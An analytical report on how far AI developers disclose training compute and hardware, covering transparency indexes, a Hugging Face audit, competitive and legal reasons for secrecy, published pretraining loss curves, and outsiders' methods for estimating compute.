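The researchers gathered their information differently each time. In 2023 they searched for what ten companies had already made public. The next edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), asked developers to fill in a report, and 14 did. On average they published new information on 16.6 questions, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44.

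In 2025, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of those that declined, one said its team was too busy and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Wan and colleagues compiled reports themselves for six of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

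The table lists the companies that met each of the nine compute questions in 2025.

| Compute question | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Compute provider | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Writer, xAI |
| Type and amount of hardware | AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Duration of the final run | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
| Division of compute among teams | DeepSeek, IBM, Writer |
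| Carbon emissions | IBM, Meta, Writer |
| Compute for the final run | IBM, Writer |
| Compute including research and development | IBM, Writer |
| Energy use | IBM, Writer |
| Water use | IBM, Writer |

IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, earned 18 of the 30 points. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Most of the other companies' points came from naming their compute provider, which reveals little when a company like Google or Amazon owns its data centers. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about the models that Epoch AI estimates took the most compute.

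The scores don't reflect how useful a disclosure is. Google named the TPUv5p chips and "multiple" pods it used for Gemini 2.5, but scored no higher on hardware than OpenAI, which disclosed nothing about its hardware. Meta lost the hardware point because it gave the chip type for Llama 4 but not the number of chips. However, it published a total of 7.38 million H100-hours, which is more useful than a chip count for calculating compute. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, that total would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

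Disclosed figures can also be inconsistent. In 2024 Writer reported training on 1,024 A100s for 74 days and gave the total as 910,000 GPU-hours, but those figures multiply to 1.8 million. The 74 days are probably right, because the 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP Writer also reported would require an MFU of 80% over 910,000 GPU-hours but a plausible 40% over 1.8 million.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell by 17.2 points between 2024 and 2025, but only nine companies appear in both editions. Their average fell from 55.3 to 49.2, or about 6 points. The other 11 points come from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

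Much of the 6-point drop comes from Mistral, whose score fell from 55 to 18 after it stopped submitting its own report and its flagship model changed from open-weight to closed. The other eight companies' scores fell by about 2 points on average, because large gains at IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at Meta, OpenAI and others.

Stricter questions also lowered the scores, though their effect can't be separated from that of other causes. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. They raised the standard because earlier editions had given points for statements as vague as saying that a language model can generate text. A few rules became easier, however. For example, a company can now earn a point for energy use by explaining that its cloud provider has the figure.

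The compute scores give better evidence of a real decline. They rose from 17% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, then fell to 26% in 2025. The number of compute questions went from seven to nine, but the additions explain little of the drop. Six of the 2025 questions have close counterparts in 2024: provider, hardware, duration, final-run compute, energy and carbon. Companies scored 29% on these six in 2025. Counting only the nine companies in both editions raises that to 33%, still far below 51%.

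Some companies clearly disclosed less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had given several figures for its Jurassic-2 model in 2024:

- 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute
- 1.2 trillion training tokens
- 570 to 760 megawatt-hours of energy
- 200 to 300 tons of CO2-equivalent
- 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 of Google's TPUv4s

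For its newer Jamba model, the company withheld all of these except the hardware, which it described as "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. On environmental impact, it referred to its compute providers' sustainability programs.

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute but no hardware figures for GPT-4. The index doesn't cover this change because it began in October 2023. Google then published Gemini 1.0 without the chip count it had given for PaLM. For both companies, the main loss of information came before the index's average fell.

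The arrival of newer companies explains part of the change among leading developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's database, counts 95 notable models in 2025, including 43 from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Google and xAI met only the compute question about the provider, and OpenAI and Anthropic met none of the compute questions. Meta, which made more notable models than any company except Google from 2014 to 2025, made three in 2025. But OpenAI and Google were already leading developers when they published detailed figures, so only Anthropic and xAI could be newer leaders that were already withholding such figures when they joined the frontier.

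### The Hugging Face audit

In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face researchers Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the site's 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026. They looked for any public sign of which chips a developer had used, a lower bar than the index set.

Their software gathers text from each model's card, any linked paper and any GitHub code repository, then searches each source for terms associated with particular chipmakers. Strong evidence, such as a reference to Nvidia's CUDA software, can be enough to identify the chipmaker. If the evidence is weaker, the software uses a language model to decide.

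The software found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. For more than 40% of models, it found no sign of any training chip.

The true share of models without real disclosure could be higher than measured. A mention of CUDA shows that code can run on an Nvidia GPU, but not that the developer trained the model on one. The strong signs for Apple and Intel include Core ML and OpenVINO, which developers mainly use to run finished models. Other errors raise the measured share, because the software doesn't track some chipmakers, such as Cerebras, and some developers disclose their chips only in Chinese-language announcements.

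The audit is a single snapshot, so it can't show whether disclosure is falling. It also covers only the type of chip, not how many were used, and the most downloaded models are not necessarily the largest. For comparison, Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI lists training hardware for 38% of the closed models in its database. Some of that information did not come from the developers, so the share of closed models whose developers disclose their chips must be lower.

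### Competition and safety

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's hardware and other details in 2023, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, but that he expected safety to become more important later.

Other developers have given competition as a reason. In 2025 Anthropic answered 27 of the index's 100 questions by saying the information was proprietary, citing its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google cited trade secrets when it declined to give compute figures. OpenAI no longer always gives a reason. Its answer to some questions about training data in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is just "Not disclosed".

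A company's business model may affect how much it has to lose from disclosure. *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares seven models from around 2024 and finds Meta's Llama 3.2 the most transparent, with 88.9 points out of 100, and xAI's Grok-2 the least, with 19.4. It suggests that startups guard their methods because they depend on selling access to models, and it quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saying that selling access "isn't our business model." However, differences between companies' business models can't easily explain why Meta later released Llama 4 without a technical report, or why the company's index score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025.

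Google's choices also don't fully fit the competition argument. The Gemini 2.5 report explains how Google's system works around failed chips and finds silent data corruption. Those details would probably help a rival build a large cluster more than the number of pods, which the report omits. But unlike the engineering details, the number of pods would reveal how much Google was willing to spend on one model.

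The safety argument is weaker for cluster figures than for training methods. To copy GPT-4, a group that knew the exact size of OpenAI's cluster would still need thousands of chips and the skill to use them. Withholding the figures also has a safety drawback, because outsiders use training compute as a rough guide to which models need close attention. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share more details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

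### What a rival could learn

A chip count alone reveals little about a model. If Meta had disclosed only that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, a rival could have calculated the cluster's peak speed as 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s and estimated that renting it would cost about $0.6 million to $1.2 million a day. The rival couldn't have calculated the training compute without knowing how long the run lasted. At 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, 30 days would give 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and 100 days 5.7 × 10^25.

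Even the correct total, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have revealed the model's design, because training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 32 trillion tokens takes about the same compute as training one with 800 billion on 8 trillion.

Adding the parameter and token counts would reveal much more:

- **Training compute.** The usual formula gives it directly, so the rival could compare it with the model's test scores. A model that performs unusually well for its compute suggests that the developer has better methods or data.
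- **Length of the run.** The cluster would need 27 days at peak speed, or about 68 days at 40% MFU. This indicates how soon the developer could train another model.
- **Design priorities.** Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 training tokens per parameter, nearly twice the ratio the Chinchilla study recommends. Training a smaller model on more data makes it cheaper to run afterward.
- **Running costs.** The active parameters largely determine how much compute each answer takes, so the rival could estimate the developer's costs and compare them with its prices.

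Google similarly told the index's researchers that training compute and parameter counts "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when published alongside details of the architecture and data. Competitors can combine such figures, because any two of training compute, active parameters and tokens give the third. AI21's 2024 figures, for example, imply that Jurassic-2 had about 83 billion active parameters.

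But Google's argument justifies withholding the combination, not every item in it. The company could publish the number of pods it used for Gemini 2.5 while keeping the training compute, parameter count and token count secret. Rivals still wouldn't know the contents of the training data, the architecture or the training settings. However, a company can't take back a published figure, and a later disclosure or leak could make that figure more revealing.

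### Security, lawsuits and export controls

Among developers, Google also most clearly cites security as a reason for disclosing less. It warned the index's researchers that bad actors could use compute figures to reverse-engineer its approach and find vulnerabilities. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which reproduces the company's answers, Google says detailed information about training data could help attackers tamper with the data or extract private information.

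The security argument for withholding data sources is plausible, since an attacker who knows which websites a developer uses could plant harmful text there. Knowing the number of TPUs would not help the attacker do that. Google and Anthropic also disclose how they protect their model weights from theft, which bears much more directly on security than the size of a cluster does. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can disclose these protections with little or no loss of security.

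Developers may disclose less because of legal risk, though this is an inference. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion in 2025. This could make developers cautious about publishing token counts, which one of the compute formulas requires. But a token count doesn't identify any book or website, and lawsuits over data don't explain why developers withhold information about their chips.

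Bommasani and colleagues raise another legal risk, that compute figures could expose companies to liability for environmental harm. Their own results suggest that this worry is not decisive, since in 2024 six companies disclosed new information on training compute, four on energy and two on carbon emissions.

Export controls are another inferred reason that would apply mainly to Chinese developers. A company that trained on smuggled Nvidia chips would have an obvious reason not to name them, and one that used Chinese chips might also keep quiet about it. Ríos and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips but has not said so in its model cards or technical reports. Among the notable labs in their audit, only Zhipu AI named Ascend chips in its training documentation.

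The best objection to blaming export controls is that DeepSeek disclosed more than the leading American companies did. It met four of the index's nine compute criteria, and its engineers wrote that regulatory constraints had limited their cluster. Export controls might explain why a Chinese company omits a particular chip, but not why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish so little, since they can buy Nvidia's best chips legally.

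### From research papers to safety reports

Developers may also publish less about hardware because they now write different kinds of documents. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in a research paper with an appendix on compute. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each answered 60% of the index's questions on risks and 80% of those on safety measures built into the model, but none on compute. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon follows the same pattern.

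Developers don't cite the change of format as a reason, and it could be a result of secrecy rather than a cause. A company that wanted to publish its GPU-hours could do so in one line, as Meta did in Llama 4's model card. Still, the format probably has some effect. Reviewers and readers expect a research paper to describe how the model was trained, so an omission is obvious. Readers of a safety report mostly want to know about risks and safeguards, so perhaps nobody asks for the chip count.

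### Why some developers still publish

Developers of open-weight models disclose more about compute. The five in the 2025 index met 40% of the compute criteria, compared with 17% for the eight developers of closed models. Without IBM and Writer, which met all the criteria, the figures are 25% and 5%. A company that has released its model's weights has less to protect. Outside engineers can also build on the model more easily if they know how the company trained it.

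Open weights don't guarantee openness about anything else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30 out of 100 on the whole index, while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80.

IBM markets its openness and advertises "enterprise-grade trust" to business customers. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so this incentive doesn't always make a company open.

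Companies that sell or rent chips can use their models to advertise the hardware. Nvidia has published how many GPUs it used to train Nemotron-4 340B and the speed it reached, which shows customers what its products can do. Google, which rents out TPUs, can advertise them by saying that it trained Gemini on them, without disclosing how many it used. Nvidia's openness has limits, since it declined to take part in the 2025 index. The advertising motive is an inference from what these companies sell.

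Efficient training can also be good publicity. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 impressed many people because it was low. A developer whose run was slow or wasteful has less reason to publish the numbers, so the published figures may make the industry look more efficient than it is.

Publicly funded and collaborative projects have other motives. BigScience did not sell access to BLOOM, so it had no such business to protect. BigCode, an open research collaboration supported by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, had the highest index score in 2024, 85, and received full marks for disclosing the data, labor and compute behind its model. Meta's OPT team also gave research reasons for its openness, even though it was part of a company.

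IBM and Writer, the two companies that met the criteria for all the compute questions in 2025, also had smaller investments to disclose. IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer put its model's cost at $7 million to $8 million. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so rivals would learn about a much larger investment from its figures.

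## Compute figures published outside model documents

OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for compute in the 2025 index, but both have published related figures elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed the total power of the data centers it rents. In autumn 2026, as developers debated whether to slow AI progress, both companies published measurements of how well their models predict text. Most of these figures describe a company's hardware as a whole or a model's performance, so they reveal little about any one training run. The figure closest to a disclosure of training compute is an upper limit that an Anthropic co-founder gave in December 2026 for most of that year's Claude models.

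### Named clusters and power totals

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the size of some of the largest clusters in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, which houses much of Anthropic's compute, had about 500,000. xAI's two Colossus data centers in Memphis had about 550,000 combined.

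OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it rents instead of a chip count. The total was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by assuming a mix of Nvidia chips. Using Epoch AI's usual allowances for servers and cooling, the same power would support only about 1.4 million actual H100s, which do less arithmetic per watt than newer chips.

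Knowing about a cluster isn't enough to determine how much of it a developer used for a given model. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on at most two-thirds of one of the clusters it had announced.

The company using a cluster can also change. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. An outsider can't tell whether Colossus 1 was used for xAI's Grok or Anthropic's Claude without knowing the dates of the training run.

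The length of the run matters even more. At 40% MFU, Colossus 1 could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a day. A developer would reach the same total by using a tenth of the cluster for ten days, and would reach 10^27 by using all of it for 100 days. Training compute can therefore differ by a factor of 100 for the same announced cluster size.

Company-wide totals also include a lot of work besides training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five leading developers and counts their research, training and inference (running finished models, mostly to answer users' requests) together. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts probably excludes the machines Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks could add around 25%.

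### Anthropic's compute allocation

Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The paper proposes that companies track how they allocate their compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic explained its methods so that other developers could use them, and published a snapshot of its own figures.

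*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company included compute among its metrics partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Outsiders can check chips and electricity more easily than they can check how much of a research project an AI system did.

A percentage split shows a company's priorities, but readers need the company's total compute to convert it into FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of a fleet that size, running for a year at 40% MFU, would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even with the total, the training share would cover every model the company trained in the period, including failed and unreleased ones, so it would only be an upper limit for any one model.

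Anthropic also said it planned to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams to monitor figures like these.

### METR's redacted assessment

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data that included training compute, headcount and benchmark results, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

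In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to the report's opening notice, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

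The agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information itself.

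METR was still critical even though Anthropic controlled the evidence. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Outside access of this kind gives the public a second opinion on confidential data, but doesn't let them examine the data themselves. That is a loss here, because other analysts might have interpreted the same compute figures differently. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

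### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, OpenAI published a different kind of internal figure. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model text that was not in its training data and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

**loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the actual next token)**

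A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a much later model about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If OpenAI averaged the loss over tokens in the usual way, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

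OpenAI tested the models on held-out code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The steeper line could partly reflect how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.

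In 2023 OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons to withhold GPT-4's details. Pachocki later acknowledged that the loss figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release "great and rare transparency".

Even so, the curve does not reveal training compute. The GPT-4 report plotted loss against compute, but with GPT-4's compute set to 1. The new chart gives the loss on an absolute scale but plots it against dates. Neither chart includes a compute figure in FLOP, so readers can't combine them to get one. The relationship in the GPT-4 report also applied only to models that OpenAI trained in the same way. Better data or a better architecture lowers the loss at the same compute, so a drop between two models could come from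 a larger run, a better method or both.

### Anthropic's loss curve

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's pretraining losses and welcomed OpenAI's figures as a kind of data that developers rarely share. The table lists some of both companies' values, taken from an article in the Chinese technology press, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It also gives each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

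| Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own scale | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

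Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but its models do not necessarily predict text three times as well, because loss also depends on the test data and on how a developer divides text into tokens. Code, for example, is often easier to predict than prose. Suppose a model's predictions for a 400-character passage add up to a total loss of 90. The average loss is 0.90 per token if the passage is divided into 100 tokens and 0.75 if it is divided into 120, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Averaged over characters, the loss is 0.225, which coincidentally equals the loss of Anthropic's November model. A change of units alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two companies.

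Kaplan accordingly plotted the two companies on separate charts. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki had also named comparison between developers as a problem with his proposal. Differences in tokenization can also complicate comparisons within one company's curve. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this.

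Each curve's direction is more informative than its height. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Both companies' losses fell faster in 2026, although Anthropic's acceleration looks milder.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything a developer does after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores range from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of these differences. Beam's reinforcement learning took more GPU-hours than its pretraining.

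If developers adopted limits based on loss, the published figures could also become less reliable. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. The company could do this, for example, by changing the training settings near the end of pretraining.

Both companies disclosed information about unreleased models, which a model card for a released product would not do. OpenAI included one in its chart and Anthropic included three, the best of which was the strongest model in use inside the company.

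### McCandlish's statement on training compute

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less (机器之心 and IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

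The statement is unusually direct for a company that had told the index's researchers in 2025 that such information was proprietary. The limit of 10^26 FLOP is about 2.6 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At the speed Meta reported for that model, a run of that size would take 69 million H100-hours, costing about $100 million to $210 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume.

A fleet's size can also be a misleading guide to the compute used in a final training run. At 40% MFU, a million H100-equivalents would reach the limit of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. If Anthropic's fleet was that large, the final runs for most of its 2026 models each used only a small part of the year's compute. This fits Denain and Wu's finding that final runs account for a minority of development spending.

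McCandlish said "most" and gave no totals for individual models, so the largest Claude models could be above 10^26 FLOP. The statement also covers only released models, so it doesn't apply to the three internal ones in Kaplan's chart.

McCandlish did not explain how Anthropic counts training compute either, including whether it counts reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Both may add a lot at Anthropic, because Kaplan named them, along with experiments, as reasons compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI development. A model pretrained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the limit if the later stages added more than a quarter of that amount.

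According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information was a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the information secret. The disadvantage was probably small, because a rival that accepts the limit as accurate learns only that a model's active parameters multiplied by its training tokens come to less than about 1.7 × 10^25. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, for example, could have any number of active parameters up to about 830 billion.

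Anthropic also stood to gain from the statement. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he couldn't see their figures. The statement supported Anthropic's case for lowering regulatory thresholds to 10^25 FLOP. It also implies that some outside estimates of Claude's training compute were too high.

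## How outsiders estimate training compute, and how well

McCandlish's statement gave outsiders a limit from the developer to check their Claude estimates against. For most closed models, outsiders have only estimates, many of them from Epoch AI, whose database Stanford HAI and others use. Some of these estimates are almost as good as disclosures, while others could be wrong by a factor of 30.

### Epoch AI's methods

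If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI enters that figure in the database. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's parameters and tokens. If it can't do that, it uses hardware and training time, and as a last resort it infers compute from indirect evidence such as benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives each entry one of three confidence levels, which it defines as 90% confidence intervals:

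- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 in either direction
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10
- **Speculative:** within a factor of about 31

Even the best confidence level, "Confident", leaves a wide range for legal purposes. A "Confident" estimate of 10^25 FLOP means the true figure could be anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, which spans the EU's threshold. But the level describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameter and dataset figures, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

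Counting operations requires few assumptions, but the result depends on which parameters the formula includes. Epoch AI works through the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The model has 213 million parameters and its developers trained it on 7.5 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, or 38% more. Most of the difference comes from two tables that convert words into numbers. They hold about 61 million parameters, but using them only requires looking up a row. Excluding these parameters brings the formula within 2% of the detailed count. In today's large models, such tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters.

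The hardware method usually requires guessing utilization. OpenAI reported in 2020 that it had trained the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, the developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix circuits, and that omission alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

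Benchmark scores are a weaker guide. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then estimates another model's compute from its score on each benchmark and combines the estimates. The method assumes that this model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves, so for leading models of 2024 Epoch AI used only reference models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

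The assumption that benchmark scores track training compute has become harder to defend. OpenAI's o3 scores far higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index, although the two have almost the same pretraining loss. A curve fitted to models like GPT-4o would probably overestimate o3's training compute by a wide margin. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are derived from those scores.

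### How much depends on utilization

Early on, Epoch AI recommended assuming 30% utilization for large language models but said it was uncertain about the best value. On its current methods page, it describes 30–50% as typical for large runs. In a separate analysis of training compute trends, it described its utilization data as poor and found only weak evidence that utilization had risen over time.

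With Denain and Wu's range for the H800, 15–35%, the highest estimate is 2.3 times the lowest, even if the chip count and duration are exactly right. The table tests both ranges on five models whose developers published enough to calculate the compute another way. The estimates use only the published GPU-hours and the chip's BF16 peak (or the equivalent 16-bit peak). The estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Beam cover only pretraining.

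| Model | Estimate at 15–35% MFU (FLOP) | Estimate at 30–50% MFU (FLOP) | From parameters and tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 1.4–3.2 × 10^23 | 2.7–4.5 × 10^23 | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.7–4.0 × 10^23 | 3.4–5.7 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.6–3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3–5.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4–3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Beam | 3.9–9.2 × 10^24 | 7.8–13 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

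Assuming 30–50% utilization works for the four older models but overestimates Beam's training compute by a factor of 2.4 to 4. At 40%, an outsider would have put Beam just above the EU's compute threshold, when it used a third of that amount. Reflection AI's GPUs had a much higher peak speed than the H100, but the company used a smaller share of that peak and also lost 23% of the elapsed time.

OPT-175B, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 all had utilization near 35%, counting any lost time included in their GPU-hours. That figure is a reasonable guess for a run on A100s or H100s, but Beam's equivalent is about 13%. Beam is only one run on newer chips, which is not enough to set a new default, but it suggests that estimates for recent mixture-of-experts models need a lower range.

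This is also an easy test because the developers published the GPU-hours. For a closed model, an outsider usually has to guess the GPU-hours too.

### GPT-4

OpenAI disclosed no hardware figures for GPT-4, so the usual estimate relies on a leak. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the chip's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, 95 days gives:

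**25,000 × 8.2 million seconds × 312 trillion × MFU = 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP × MFU**

SemiAnalysis put GPT-4's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) at 32–36%, which gives a total of 2.0 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the leak had covered only the chips and the duration, a reader assuming an MFU of 15–35% would have estimated 0.96 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and could not have been sure that GPT-4 was above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

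The leak also included about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, which give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement is less reassuring than it would be in a technical report, because both sets of figures became public through the same article and someone could have calculated one from the other.

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" entry because the estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and duration. Taken literally, a factor of 31 in either direction from the estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP gives a range from 7 × 10^23, barely more than LLaMA 65B, to 7 × 10^26. The reported chips could not have reached a tenth of that upper figure in 95 days, even at peak speed. The range therefore mainly reflects doubt about the reports, and a reader who believes them can use a far narrower one.

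### GPT-5

Outsiders estimating GPT-5's training compute had to start from the finished product. A smaller model is cheaper and faster to run, because producing each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and requires the chips to read those parameters from memory. A model's price and speed are therefore clues to its size, but the price also includes a profit margin, and the speed also depends on the chips and how many users share them.

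Outsiders estimate that GPT-5's training used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that total with about 83 trillion tokens, and one with 200 billion would need about 42 trillion. OpenAI has confirmed neither the parameter count nor the token count. An outsider who misjudges the parameter count by a factor of two, and has no independent evidence on the token count, will get a total that is off by at least that factor.

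Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI made GPT-5 by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance about tenfold.

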